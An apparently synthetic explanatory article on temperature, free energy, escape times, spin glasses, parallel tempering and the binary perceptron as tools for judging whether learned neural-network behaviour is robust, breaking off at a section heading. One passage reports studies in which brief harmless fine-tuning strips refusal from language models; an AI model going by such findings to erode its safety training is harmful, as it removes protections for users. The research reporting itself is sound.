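# Temperature and neural network loss landscapes: what statistical physics can say about robust and fragile solutions

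## What temperature means for a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A toy classifier may have a thousand of them, while GPT-2 small, a modest language model by current standards, has 124 million. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and the loss measures how badly they fit. Researchers call the function that gives the loss for each setting of the weights the loss landscape. They picture it as hilly country, with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as the height of the ground.

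At each step of gradient descent, the computer finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the weights a short way in that direction. The learning rate sets the length of the step. The full set of examples is usually too large to go through every time, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random sample called a minibatch. Language models go through this process more than once, starting with pretraining on a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller set of examples, chosen to make the model follow instructions, say, or refuse dangerous requests, or answer questions about medicine.

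Later fine-tuning erases some, but not all, of what a network has learned. Statistical physics offers a way to think about why some of it survives, because physicists have long studied how heat moves a material between its many possible arrangements. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the loss to energy, the weights to particles, and random noise in the weights to heat.

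### The Boltzmann distribution and free energy

Suppose that the weights slide downhill on the loss and also receive, at every moment, a random kick in every direction. The strength of the kicks depends on a number T, the temperature. The weights then never come to rest, but after long enough the odds of finding them in any given place stop changing. A setting w turns up with probability

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T),

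where L(w) is its loss. This is the Boltzmann distribution. Temperature here has the same units as the loss, and it fixes how large a difference in loss has to be before it matters. Take two settings whose losses differ by 0.01. At T = 0.01 the better one is 2.7 times as probable as the other; at T = 0.001 it is 22,000 times as probable.

Single points matter little, though, because a network has uncountably many and almost never returns to the same one. A region's share of the probability depends on the probability density at its points and on its volume. Physicists call the logarithm of that volume the entropy S. A region with loss near L therefore has a total probability proportional to exp(S) × exp(−L/T), which equals exp(−(L − TS)/T). L − TS is the free energy F, and the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability.

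A small example shows how this can reverse the order of two solutions. A basin is a region around a minimum from which training without noise returns to that minimum. Suppose basin A has a minimum loss of 0 and curvature 100 in each of 10 directions, so moving a distance x along any one of them raises the loss by ½ × 100 × x². Basin B has a minimum loss of 0.01 and curvature 1 in each of its 10 directions. Noise moves the weights about √(T/k) from the minimum in a direction of curvature k. They therefore move ten times as far in B as in A along each direction, which gives them 10¹⁰ times the volume to move in.

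In a basin of this shape with d directions, the entropy is −(d/2) ln k plus terms that are the same for both basins and can go. (The noise also lifts the average loss by T/2 per direction whatever the curvature, so that cancels too.) What remains is

F = L + (dT/2) ln k.

For A, this gives F = 0 + 5T × ln 100, or about 23T. For B, the logarithm of 1 is zero, so F stays at 0.01. The two are equal at T = 0.01/23.03, or about 0.00043. A is the more probable basin below that temperature, and B is above it. The change is abrupt, with B's share of the probability rising from about 12% at T = 0.0004 to about 95% at T = 0.0005. Physicists would say that A is favoured energetically, because it is deeper, and B entropically, because it is wider.

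The number of directions matters as much as the curvature. If the same two basins differed in 1,000 directions rather than 10, the crossover temperature would fall a hundredfold, to about 0.0000043. Real networks have millions of weights, so a small advantage in width across many directions can outweigh a visible advantage in loss, even at temperatures that look negligible.

Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, used this form of the entropy to argue that a wide, shallow minimum can be a better choice than a deep, narrow one. A standard objection to such arguments is that in many networks one can multiply the weights of one layer by some number, such as ten, and divide those of the next by the same number, which changes the curvature without changing any output. Zhang and colleagues reply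 that their entropy depends on the product of all the curvatures, which this rescaling does not change. That is true only when the effects on the individual curvatures cancel exactly, as they do when equal numbers of weights are multiplied and divided. The formula also fails where a curvature is zero, since ln 0 is minus infinity, and large networks have many directions that are flat or nearly so. Zhang and colleagues therefore left the smallest curvatures out of the sum.

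### How long a network stays where it is

The Boltzmann distribution gives the odds after unlimited time. A training run has a limited number of steps, and to get from A to B in that time the weights may have to climb. Among all the paths between two basins, take the one whose highest point is lowest. The rise from the bottom of the starting basin to that pass is the barrier ΔL, and the average time to get across is roughly

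τ ≈ τ₀ exp(ΔL/T).

The exponential is Arrhenius's law from nineteenth-century chemistry. Eyring and Kramers later worked out the factor τ₀, which depends on the curvature at the minimum and at the pass. According to *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011), mathematicians did not complete the proof of the formula for many dimensions until 2004.

We can place a pass at loss 0.02 between A and B and make it as narrow as A, with curvature 100 in the nine sideways directions and −100 along the crossing. The Eyring–Kramers formula then gives τ₀ = 2π/100, which is 63 steps if each step advances time by 0.001. At T = 0.004, ΔL/T is 5 and its exponential is 148, so the weights take about 9,000 steps on average to leave A. At T = 0.001, the ratio is 20 and its exponential is 485 million, so the same escape takes 30 billion steps.

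At that lower temperature, B holds over 99.999% of the probability, but a network that starts in A will stay there for as long as anyone observes it. Physicists call a state like A metastable, meaning that it lasts a very long time even though it is not the most probable state. Going from B back to A takes about 450,000 times as long as going from A to B, even though the climb is only 0.01, half as high. This is because B is a wide basin, and the weights rarely reach the narrow way out as they move around in it.

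Berglund also reports that escape times follow an exponential distribution when the noise is weak. About 37% of runs last longer than the average, and a run that has already lasted a long time is no closer to escaping than one that has just begun. Surviving many noisy steps is therefore only limited evidence that a solution is stable. If a solution has survived 10,000 steps, its average escape time is probably not 1,000 steps, but it may well be 20,000.

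### Where the noise comes from

The most direct way to give a network a temperature is to add noise to its weights during training. In *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023) add a random number of typical size √(2ηT) to every weight at every step, where η is the step size and T is the temperature. They compute the slope from all the examples so that there is no other source of noise. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, leads to the Boltzmann distribution at the chosen T if the steps are small. Jules and colleagues use it to study the landscape, not to model ordinary training. Because they know the temperature exactly, they can infer the landscape's shape from how the loss responds.

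Ordinary training also produces noise, because the gradient computed from a minibatch differs from the true gradient by a random error. Larger batches reduce this error and larger learning rates amplify its effect, so the effective temperature is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The relation is only approximate because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which has consequences for image classifiers in particular.

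Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, tested whether a temperature can be measured from SGD without assuming one. They trained small image networks at many fixed learning rates, for 1.6 million steps each, and recorded the average loss U and an estimate of the entropy S based on the distances between successive settings of the weights. They then computed temperature as physics defines it, the rate at which energy changes with entropy, dU/dS. In a network too small to fit all its training images, the temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate. A larger network that could fit every image behaved the same way at moderate learning rates, but at low ones its temperature decayed towards zero. This is because once the network fits every example perfectly, the slope of the loss is zero on every minibatch, so the noise disappears. The entropy estimate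 is crude in so many dimensions, but the temperature depends only on differences in entropy.

The evidence for language models is thinner. In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) pretrained GPT-2 small several times, varying only the final learning rate. Over most of the range, the final loss was close to 3.145 plus 110 times the final learning rate. This linear relationship is expected if the learning rate acts as a temperature and each steep direction has an equal share of the thermal energy. From the slope, they estimate that about 5 million directions are steep, 4% of the total. This estimate relies on a simplified version of the optimiser. At the lowest learning rates, the loss rises again instead of following the line, probably because the network cools too fast to stay in equilibrium.

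The last source of temperature is Bayesian statistics, which involves no motion through the landscape. A prior distribution over the weights is multiplied by the probability of the data given those weights. With P examples and an average loss L that measures minus the logarithm of each example's probability, the resulting posterior is proportional to exp(−P × L) times the prior. This is a Boltzmann distribution with T = 1/P, so more data means a lower temperature. In the two-basin example, the crossover at 0.00043 corresponds to about 2,300 examples. If the prior treats both basins alike and the landscape keeps its shape as data are added, the posterior puts more probability on the wide basin B below that number and on A above it. Other temperatures are also possible, and researchers who sample from the posteriors of language models set the inverse temperature to suit the measurement.

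The "temperature" setting familiar to users of chatbots is a different quantity. A language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every token) a score, and the program that picks the word divides the scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains. If two words score 2 and 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the program always picks the word with the highest score. The formula is again Boltzmann's, but it applies to words while the weights stay fixed, so a model whose weights are at a low temperature can still produce wild text at a high output temperature.

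### What changes when the loss changes

The discussion so far assumes a fixed loss landscape, but fine-tuning replaces it with one defined by the new examples. Unless the developer mixes in some of the old examples, the old loss no longer affects the weight updates.

A learned behaviour is robust if it persists under further training that does not aim to remove it, and fragile if such training removes it. Whether a behaviour counts as robust or fragile therefore depends on the kind and amount of training. Refusal in language models is the best-known example of a fragile behaviour. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took models that answered almost no harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the models then answered 85.7% of the harmful requests. Accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10% in the comparable test,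 so the models had not lost ability in general.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a more robust effect. The team pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights, and for one of them made about 1% of the training text synthetic stories and articles in which AI systems behave well. On questions offering a good and a bad course of action, that model chose the bad one 9% of the time, against 45% for a model without the extra text. After both went through the same further training, the figures were 9% and 34% under a system prompt asking for good conduct. This was an easy test of robustness because the further training included safety examples. Bad behaviour did not last in a model pretrained on stories of misbehaving AI, which ended up better behaved than the one without extra text.

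One of three ways a solution can disappear is that noise carries the weights over a barrier in the loss landscape. The escape time then depends on the temperature of the fine-tuning run.

The new loss can also remove the minimum. Fine-tuning can be pictured as a tilt added to the old surface. A slight tilt moves the bottom of basin A a little to one side. If the tilt is steeper than the steepest part of the basin's wall (a slope of about 1 in the example, for a wall shaped like a cosine wave), the basin no longer has a bottom, and the weights leave it at zero temperature without climbing anything. With the old loss gone from training, the height of the barrier on the old landscape makes no difference. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler version, in which fine-tuning starts at right angles to the few steep directions that a safety behaviour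 depends on, and the curvature of the new loss then bends the path into them. Under the paper's assumptions, which include descent without noise and a model that starts out perfectly aligned, the displacement in those directions grows at least as the square of the training time and the damage as its fourth power, so doubling the length of a short run would multiply the damage by sixteen.

The weights can also drift. Where the loss is flat, noise too weak to push them over any barrier still moves them in a random walk. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) shows in a small model of the sense of smell that minibatch noise alone keeps changing how the network represents its inputs after training is complete, with no measurable change in performance. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural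 representations*, separates the motion into fast jitter in the steep directions and slow diffusion along the flat ones. In several of the networks solved in that paper, the diffusion rate is proportional to the cube of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate slows the drift eightfold. Because performance on the task stays intact, drift endangers only behavior that the current loss does not measure. Refusal could be one such behavior when the fine-tuning data contain no requests that the model should refuse.

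Temperature governs the first of these routes and also affects the drift. It is much less clear whether measurements made with noise on the old landscape can also predict the effect of a change in the landscape itself, as the two basins show. If fine-tuning moves the weights a fixed distance of 0.01 along one direction, the old loss rises by 0.005 in narrow A and by 0.00005 in wide B. If instead the old examples stay in the mix and the new ones add a constant slope of 0.1, the weights come to rest where the two slopes balance. That point is 0.001 from the bottom of A but 0.1 from the bottom of B, so the old loss rises by 0.00005 in A and by 0.005 in B. A wider basin therefore reduces the rise in old loss from a given displacement but increases the rise from a given force.

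Fine-tuning without the old examples looks more like the case of fixed distance. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate the rise in the old loss as half the squared distance moved times the curvature in the direction of the move, and their experiments roughly agree. They pretrained a language model of 60 million weights with a method designed to find flat regions of the loss landscape, then fine-tuned it on computer code. Its pretraining loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 after standard pretraining for the same performance on the code. But the direction of the move is not known in advance, and the quadratic formula holds only for short moves.

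## Spin glasses: how states change with temperature and how parallel tempering samples them

We can compare the free energies of two basins by hand, but comparing an astronomical number of basins takes better tools, most of which come from the study of spin glasses. The original spin glasses are magnetic alloys whose atoms sit at random places. Each atom acts as a small magnet, called a spin. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way, others when they point opposite ways, and no arrangement gives every pair its lowest energy. The alloy therefore has a huge number of imperfect arrangements with about equally low energy.

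### The spherical p-spin model

Theorists often work with a model that is further from any real metal but that they can solve exactly when the number of spins N is very large. In the spherical p-spin model, the spins interact in groups of p. For p = 3 the energy is

H = −Σ Jᵢⱼₖ sᵢ sⱼ sₖ,

where the sum runs over every group of three different spins. The spins are ordinary real numbers, and the only constraint is that their squares add up to N, which confines the system to the surface of a sphere in N dimensions. Each coupling J is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 3/N², and it never changes afterwards. In the comparison with a neural network, H corresponds to the loss and the spins to the weights. The couplings correspond to the training data, since they give the landscape its shape while the spins move about on it.

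Physicists measure how similar two configurations are by their overlap, q = (1/N) Σ sᵢsᵢ′. The overlap is 1 for identical configurations and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

In *The p-spin spherical spin glass model*, Barrat tracks the overlap between a system in equilibrium and its own earlier configuration. At T = 0.7, this overlap soon decays to zero because the spins move over the whole sphere. Closer to the dynamic transition at T_d = √(3/8) ≈ 0.612, the overlap stays at a plateau before it falls, and the plateau lengthens until it becomes infinite at T_d. Below T_d, a system in equilibrium stays in one small region of the sphere, and its overlap with its earlier configuration never drops below about one half.

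The sphere has then broken up into many such regions, each a metastable state. Their number grows as exp(NΣ), where N is the number of spins and Σ is the complexity. At T_d, Σ is about 0.0132, which gives roughly half a million states for 1,000 spins and more than 10⁵⁷ for 10,000.

*Recent Applications of Dynamical Mean-Field Methods* (2023) explains that the equilibrium properties just below T_d continue those of the high-temperature phase. A plot of average energy against temperature would therefore show nothing unusual at T_d = 0.612, even though moving from one state to another now takes exponentially long.

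On further cooling, the probability moves to deeper but fewer states. Depth again competes with volume, but here the number of states also adds to the entropy. At the equilibrium transition, T_s ≈ 0.586, the complexity of the dominant states reaches zero, and below it a few of the lowest states hold nearly all the probability.

These results describe a system already in equilibrium. Training a network is more like a quench, in which a system starts from a random configuration and moves at once to a low temperature. Cugliandolo and Kurchan solved this case in 1993 in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*. The energy falls towards a threshold and stays above it for any time that does not grow with N. At zero temperature the threshold is −√(4/3), or −1.155 per spin, while the lowest state, calculated from Barrat's equations, is at about −1.172.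 This 1.5% gap remains because the landscape changes at the threshold. Above the threshold, almost every point where the slope is zero is a saddle with some way down. The smallest curvature reaches zero at the threshold, and below it almost every such point is a minimum behind barriers proportional to N.

The quenched system still moves, but more and more slowly, which physicists call ageing. Cugliandolo and Kurchan found that the overlap between the configurations at an earlier time t′ and a later time t falls as (t′/t)^ν, where ν lies between 0 and 1. Because only the ratio of the times matters, a system of age 100 changes as much in the next 100 units of time as a system of age 10,000 does in the next 10,000. Over just 100 units, the older system would appear to have stopped.

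### Following one state

To study a single state among so many, Franz and Parisi (1995), in *Recipes for metastable states in Spin Glasses*, take a typical configuration at temperature T′ as a reference. They then calculate the free energy of a second copy of the system at temperature T, held at a chosen overlap q with the reference. The Franz–Parisi potential V(q) is this free energy minus that of an unconstrained copy. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) describes V as measuring how unlikely the two copies are to have that overlap.

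With both copies at the same temperature, V is zero at q = 0, since nearly all configurations on a high-dimensional sphere are unrelated to the reference. Above T_d, V rises steadily with q, so a copy that starts near the reference drifts away. At T_d a flat spot appears, and below T_d it becomes a second minimum, where both copies are in the same state. The height of this minimum is T × Σ per spin, because two independent copies land in the same one of exp(NΣ) states with probability about exp(−NΣ). The height reaches zero at T_s.

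The potential also gives an estimate of how long a state lasts. At T = 0.6, Franz and Parisi's formula puts the second minimum at an overlap of 0.6 and a height of 0.00489 per spin. The highest point on the way out is at 0.00661, so the barrier is about 0.0017 per spin. For 1,000 spins, the Arrhenius factor is only about 18, and the system escapes easily. For 10,000 spins, it is about 3 trillion. A simulation of a small system can therefore miss the dynamic transition completely.

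Barrat, Burioni and Mézard (1995), in *Dynamics within metastable states in a mean-field spin glass*, solved the motion of a system that starts in equilibrium at T′ = 0.605 and then continues at T = 0.6. The system settles quickly within its original state and shows no ageing. A state also survives heating above T_d, up to a limit that depends on its depth. Calculated from their formulas, this limit is about 0.67 for the states at the threshold and 0.79 for the deepest ones.

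At T = 0.7, a system started at random wanders over the whole sphere without entering any of the deep states, while a system started inside a deep state at a lower temperature and then warmed to 0.7 stays there. Both behaviors last for as long as anyone is likely to watch, but only the first is typical of equilibrium at that temperature. If a state withstands a certain amount of noise, we can therefore conclude that the temperature is below that state's own limit, but not that the state holds much of the probability or that training from a random start would ever reach it.

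In the pure three-spin model, changing the temperature rescales all the states without changing their order in free energy, so the state with the lowest free energy at one temperature also has the lowest at any other temperature where it exists. Franz and Parisi stress that this is far from typical. It depends on every term in the energy containing the same number of spins, and it fails in mixed models, such as those with both three-spin and four-spin interactions.

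In *Following states in temperature in the spherical s+p-spin glass model*, Sun, Crisanti and colleagues (2012) studied a model that mixes three- and four-spin interactions, with T_d = 0.805 and T_s = 0.762. They calculated how an equilibrium state at T = 0.805 changes under very slow cooling. At 0.7525 it splits into exponentially many smaller states. At 0.4794 the second minimum of the Franz–Parisi potential disappears, and the system loses its last similarity to the original configuration. The system does not have to climb a barrier for this to happen. Cooling leaves the energy of every configuration unchanged and shifts only the balance of energy and entropy. The calculation cannot predict where the system goes next, which Sun and colleagues leave as an open problem.

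They also found that other states overtake those that dominate at T_s as soon as the temperature falls further. Barrat, Franz and Parisi (1997), in *Temperature evolution and bifurcations of metastable states in mean-field spin glasses*, had looked for such crossings but found only that states split.

The starting point also matters more in mixed models than in pure ones. In the pure model, a quench to zero temperature ends at the same threshold energy from any starting configuration typical of a temperature above T_d. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, studied the same quench in the three- and four-spin mixture. If the starting configuration is typical of a temperature below a certain onset temperature, which is higher than T_d, the quench ends below the threshold energy and the final configuration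 still resembles the first. They could follow the equations only to times of about 1,000, so the final values are partly extrapolated. Still, their result undermines a common belief that the final state doesn't depend on the starting point in any of these models, and it gives some theoretical support to starting an optimisation from a good initial guess.

The most extreme case is temperature chaos, in which a very small change in temperature completely reorganises the equilibrium configurations. Physicists study it mostly in the Edwards–Anderson model, where spins on a three-dimensional lattice are either +1 or −1 and interact only with their neighbours. *Temperature chaos in 3D Ising Spin Glasses is driven by rare events* (2013) measures it with a number that is 1 when typical configurations at two temperatures are indistinguishable and 0 when they have nothing in common. In systems small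 enough to simulate, most samples (sets of couplings) show little chaos and a few show a great deal. The fraction of chaotic samples grows with system size, according to *Temperature chaos is a non-local effect* (2016).

The review *Spin-glass dynamics* (2024) reports that a small change in the couplings or in an external magnetic field can also reorganise a spin glass, and that temperature chaos is by far the weakest of these effects. This comparison is more relevant to whether a solution survives further training, because fine-tuning changes the data, which correspond to the couplings. A spin-glass state that is stable against a change of temperature may well be unstable against a change of similar size in the landscape. Whether this holds for neural networks is an empirical question.

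### Parallel tempering, step by step

Finding which states are most probable at a low temperature requires sampling at that temperature, but a single run stays in the first deep state it enters. Parallel tempering, also called replica exchange, uses hotter copies of the system to avoid this problem.

1. Choose a ladder of temperatures. The lowest is the one of interest, and the highest is hot enough for the system to move freely. Start one copy of the system at each.
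2. Run every copy for a while at its own temperature, with random spin flips or, for continuous weights, with Langevin steps.
3. Take two copies i and j at neighbouring temperatures, and note their inverse temperatures β and energies E.
4. Exchange their configurations with probability min(1, exp[(βᵢ − βⱼ)(Eᵢ − Eⱼ)]).
5. Return to step 2, and record what passes through each temperature.

Suppose the colder copy has β = 1.1 and energy −120, and the hotter one has β = 1.0 and energy −100. The exponent is 0.1 × (−20) = −2, so the exchange happens with probability exp(−2), or 0.135. If the energies were reversed, the exponent would be +2 and the exchange would always happen, so low-energy configurations tend to move to the cold end.

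In the first case, the Boltzmann weight of the pair is exp(1.1 × 120 + 1.0 × 100) = exp(232) before the exchange and exp(1.1 × 100 + 1.0 × 120) = exp(230) after it. The acceptance probability is the ratio of the second weight to the first, exp(−2). This choice satisfies detailed balance, which, as *Monte Carlo Methods for Rough Free Energy Landscapes* (2011) explains, makes the copies at each temperature converge to the correct equilibrium distribution for that temperature. The exchanges also let a cold configuration leave a state without climbing a barrier at low temperature. It moves to higher temperatures, changes completely there, and returns to low temperature in a different state.

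Convergence may take far too long, however, so users of the method need to check it.

The swap rate is the first thing to look at. Smith, Campbell and Albash (2024), in *Optimizing Temperature Distributions for Training Neural Quantum States using Parallel Tempering*, trained small neural networks to represent the lowest-energy state of a quantum system, on a problem designed with a deep false minimum. With ten copies and their initial choice of temperatures, two neighbouring pairs practically never exchanged configurations, and none of 50 runs found the right answer. When the program adjusted the temperatures until all pairs swapped equally often, runs began to succeed, even with only seven copies. (Temperature in this work sets the weight of an entropy of the network's outputs. It is not the strength of noise in the weights, so the experiment tests the method and has little bearing on thermal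 loss landscapes.)

Copies can swap often between neighbouring temperatures without any of them travelling the whole ladder, so researchers also measure the round-trip time, which a copy needs to go from the hottest temperature to the coldest and back. The copies move up and down at random, so this time grows roughly as the square of the number of temperatures, according to *Correlations between the dynamics of parallel tempering and the free-energy landscape* (2012). Temperature chaos can make it much longer, because hardly any copy gets past a point where typical configurations at two neighbouring temperatures have little in common. *Cluster moves with an entropic reservoir accelerate low-temperature simulations* (Chilin, Marinari and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier simulations of 1,000 samples with 32,768 spins each, in which the slowest sample took about 32,000 times as long as the fastest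 to mix across the ladder.

In standard parallel tempering, that mixing time is a good estimate of the time to reach equilibrium, but Chilin and colleagues show that this does not hold in general. When they added moves that flip whole clusters of spins at once, round trips became about 1,000 times shorter than the time to equilibrium, so copies travelled up and down the ladder many times while the averages were still wrong. They detected this using an exact relation between the energy and the similarity of two copies that holds only in equilibrium. Of 2,000 samples with 2,744 spins each, 129 accounted for the remaining error at an intermediate stage of the run. These samples showed particularly strong temperature chaos, but their round-trip times were similar to those of the other samples.

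Another check uses two independent ladders for the same system. At each temperature, one repeatedly records the overlap between the two copies and plots a histogram. Several peaks mean several states, and if the histogram keeps changing during the run, the sampling is incomplete. A single peak at zero is harder to interpret. Franz and Parisi point out that the p-spin model between T_s and T_d has only this one peak, because there are exponentially many states and the two copies are almost never in the same one. The same histogram appears above T_d, where there are no separate states. The overlap of a copy with its own past, measured at a fixed temperature and without swaps, distinguishes the two cases.

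Finally, one can compare runs that start cold and heat up with runs that start hot and cool down. If the two sets give different averages at any temperature, at least one of them is out of equilibrium there. The two systems at T = 0.7 described above would fail this test. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both sets may have missed the same states.

### What it costs

The number of copies depends on the heat capacity C, the rate at which the average energy of the whole system rises with temperature. Two copies at T and T + ΔT differ in β by about ΔT/T² and in average energy by about CΔT, so the exponent in the swap rule is typically about −C(ΔT/T)². *Some aspects of infinite range models of spin glasses* (2007) gives the same dependence on (ΔT)² and C for the acceptance rate. Keeping the exponent near −1 requires neighbouring temperatures to differ by a fraction of about 1/√C. About 48%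 of attempted swaps then succeed if the energies are normally distributed. If C is roughly constant, every step should be the same fraction of the temperature, and *Effects of setting the temperatures in the parallel tempering Monte Carlo algorithm* (2019) reports that such geometric ladders are commonly used.

A million steep directions, each contributing half a unit, would make C 500,000. Adjacent temperatures would then have to be 0.14% apart, so a tenfold range would take ln 10 × √500,000, or about 1,600 copies. With 160 copies, the exponent would typically be −100, and only one or two swaps in a trillion would succeed. Even a twofold temperature range would take about 490 copies. If GPT-2 small has 5 million steep directions, as estimated, a tenfold range would take about 3,600 copies.

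The copies can run in parallel on separate machines, but each must still random-walk along the temperature ladder. With 1,600 temperatures, a round trip takes on the order of 1,600², or about 2.6 million, swap attempts per copy. In *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations*, Hukushima and Nemoto rule out skipping temperatures by swapping copies at distant temperatures directly, because the acceptance rate falls exponentially with the difference in β.

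These figures assume a smooth landscape, and a rugged one is harder to sample. Chilin and colleagues aimed to sample the Edwards–Anderson model at T = 0.2, about a fifth of its transition temperature. Standard parallel tempering on modern processors let them simulate 1,728 spins, and 2,744 in a few samples. With the cluster moves they reached 4,096 spins, using about 2.5 million processor hours for some 2,000 samples. Full thermal sampling of a large network over a wide range of temperatures is therefore infeasible unless its landscape is much easier to sample than that of a spin glass, or the sampling stays close to one solution.

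### Do neural networks behave like glasses?

*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska et al., 2015) makes the best-known argument that neural network loss landscapes resemble the energy landscapes of spin glasses. It shows that the loss of a simplified network has the same form as the energy of the spherical p-spin model, with p equal to the number of layers. If real networks followed this model, nearly all the local minima of a large network would lie in a narrow band just above the lowest loss. Training would then reach a similar loss whichever of these minima it found, which would explain why a method as crude as gradient descent works so well. But the derivation treats quantities inside the network as independent when they are not, and Huang and Deng note that nobody has verified its assumptions for practical architectures.

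In *Comparing Dynamics: Deep Neural Networks versus Glassy Systems* (2019), Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured how far the weights of several networks moved between an earlier and a later time in training, the kind of measurement that reveals ageing in a spin glass. Training slowed down, but in networks with more weights than they needed, the cause was a growing number of flat directions. Once the loss was close to zero, the weights diffused along the bottom of the landscape. Networks too small for their data behaved much more like ordinary glasses. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found a similar difference between the two kinds of network when they measured the temperature of SGD.

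Flat directions and barriers can produce similar curves of loss against time, so slow progress alone is poor evidence of a glass. The same caution applies to grokking, the late jump in test accuracy that some researchers have compared to the relaxation of a glass. The geometry of the solutions distinguishes flat directions from barriers more clearly. In the pure p-spin model, the minima below the threshold are isolated points behind barriers proportional to N. Huang and Deng report that in large networks, by contrast, separate training runs end at solutions connected by a curved path of nearly constant low loss. They also cite Nguyen's proof that, for certain networks with far more weights than their data require, the set of all weights below any given loss is connected. The straight line between two solutions in such a network can cross a high ridge even though there is no energetic barrier,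 because another path goes around it.

The curvatures also differ. At a typical p-spin minimum, they follow a semicircular distribution whose lower edge reaches zero only at the threshold. Huang and Deng report that in a trained network, most curvatures are close to zero and a few are very large. The picture of a system trapped in one of exponentially many isolated states therefore fits a large network badly, at least if it has many continuous weights. This removes one reason to expect a learned solution to be stable. A barrier that grows with the number of weights would protect the solution against noise almost indefinitely, but if there is a level path out, any protection has to come from the path being narrow or long.

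Spin-glass methods can help describe a trained network even if its training was not glassy. *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) treats each neuron as a spin with value +1 or −1 and uses the network's weights as the couplings between spins. It then samples 1,000 configurations at each of a range of temperatures and calculates their average overlap. Most of the experiments use networks with three layers of 256 neurons. At high temperatures, trained and random networks have similar overlaps, but as the temperature falls, the overlap rises much further in the trained networks.

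In one run on handwritten digits, Li compared the network after 792 and 3,168 training steps. The training loss was the same at both points and the test accuracy was above 99.9%, but the overlap had risen considerably. Networks that had memorised wrong labels also had a recognisable curve, with high overlaps that persisted to higher temperatures. The curve therefore shows changes that the loss does not. But the temperature in this experiment acts on the neurons while the weights stay fixed, so it cannot show whether barriers separate different sets of weights. These experiments also did not test whether a network with a high overlap keeps what it has learned when training continues on other data.

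## The perceptron with binary weights: isolated solutions and dense clusters

Large networks with many continuous weights behave little like glasses, but a much simpler network with two-valued weights behaves more like one. The perceptron models a single neuron. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. In the binary perceptron every weight is also +1 or −1, so there are 2ᴺ possible settings of the weights. The distance between two settings is the number of weights in which they differ.

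The task is to memorise αN random patterns, each a string of N random signs with a random label. The load α is the number of patterns per weight. The loss is the number of patterns the perceptron gets wrong, and a solution is a setting with zero loss. Each pattern rules out about half of all settings, so the average number of solutions is 2ᴺ × 2⁻ᵅᴺ, which stays above 1 until α = 1. This average is misleading because rare sets of patterns with very many solutions inflate it. In 1989 Krauth and Mézard used spin-glass methods to calculate that solutions typically run out at α ≈ 0.833. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) recounts how mathematicians took more than three decades to prove this.

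### Why typical solutions are isolated

Krauth and Mézard's analysis also implied that typical solutions lie far apart. Huang, Wong and Kabashima later found, more precisely, that a typical solution has no other solution within a distance proportional to N.

A rough count shows why. With 10,001 weights and a load of 0.2, there are 2,000 patterns. A pattern's score is its sum multiplied by its label, so a positive score means a correct answer. In a typical solution, the scores are spread roughly like the positive half of a bell curve of width √N, or 100, and about 32 patterns have the lowest possible score, 1. Flipping one weight moves every score up or down by 2, so each of those 32 patterns fails with probability one half. The new setting is therefore a solution with probability 2⁻³². The chance that at least one of the 10,001 possible flips gives another solution is about 2 in a million.

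Flipping k of a solution's N weights shifts each pattern's score by an amount of order √k, and the probability that all patterns are still classified correctly is about exp(−c√(kN)), where c depends on the load. At most (eN/k)ᵏ weight settings lie at distance k. When k is a small enough fraction of N, these are too few to offset the low probability that each one is a solution, so a typical solution differs from every other solution in at least a fixed fraction of its weights.

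This count was easier to turn into a proof for the symmetric binary perceptron, a variant that Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019) introduced in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*. It has no labels and accepts a pattern if its sum lies between −κ√N and κ√N. For this model, the average number of solutions is a good guide to the typical number. The capacity is −ln 2/ln P, where P is the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −κ and κ. For κ = 1 this gives 1.82. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, proved that typical solutions of this model are isolated, given an assumption about the critical points of one function. Abbe, Li and Sly proved the same result by a different method.

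Isolation remained unproved for the original model until October 2026, when Gong and Li proved it at every load. All but a fraction exp(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within a distance δN, where c and δ depend on the load. The main difficulty was that the number of solutions varies too much from one set of patterns to the next. GPT-6, a language model from OpenAI, proposed getting around this by letting the number of patterns be random.

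### Dense clusters and local entropy

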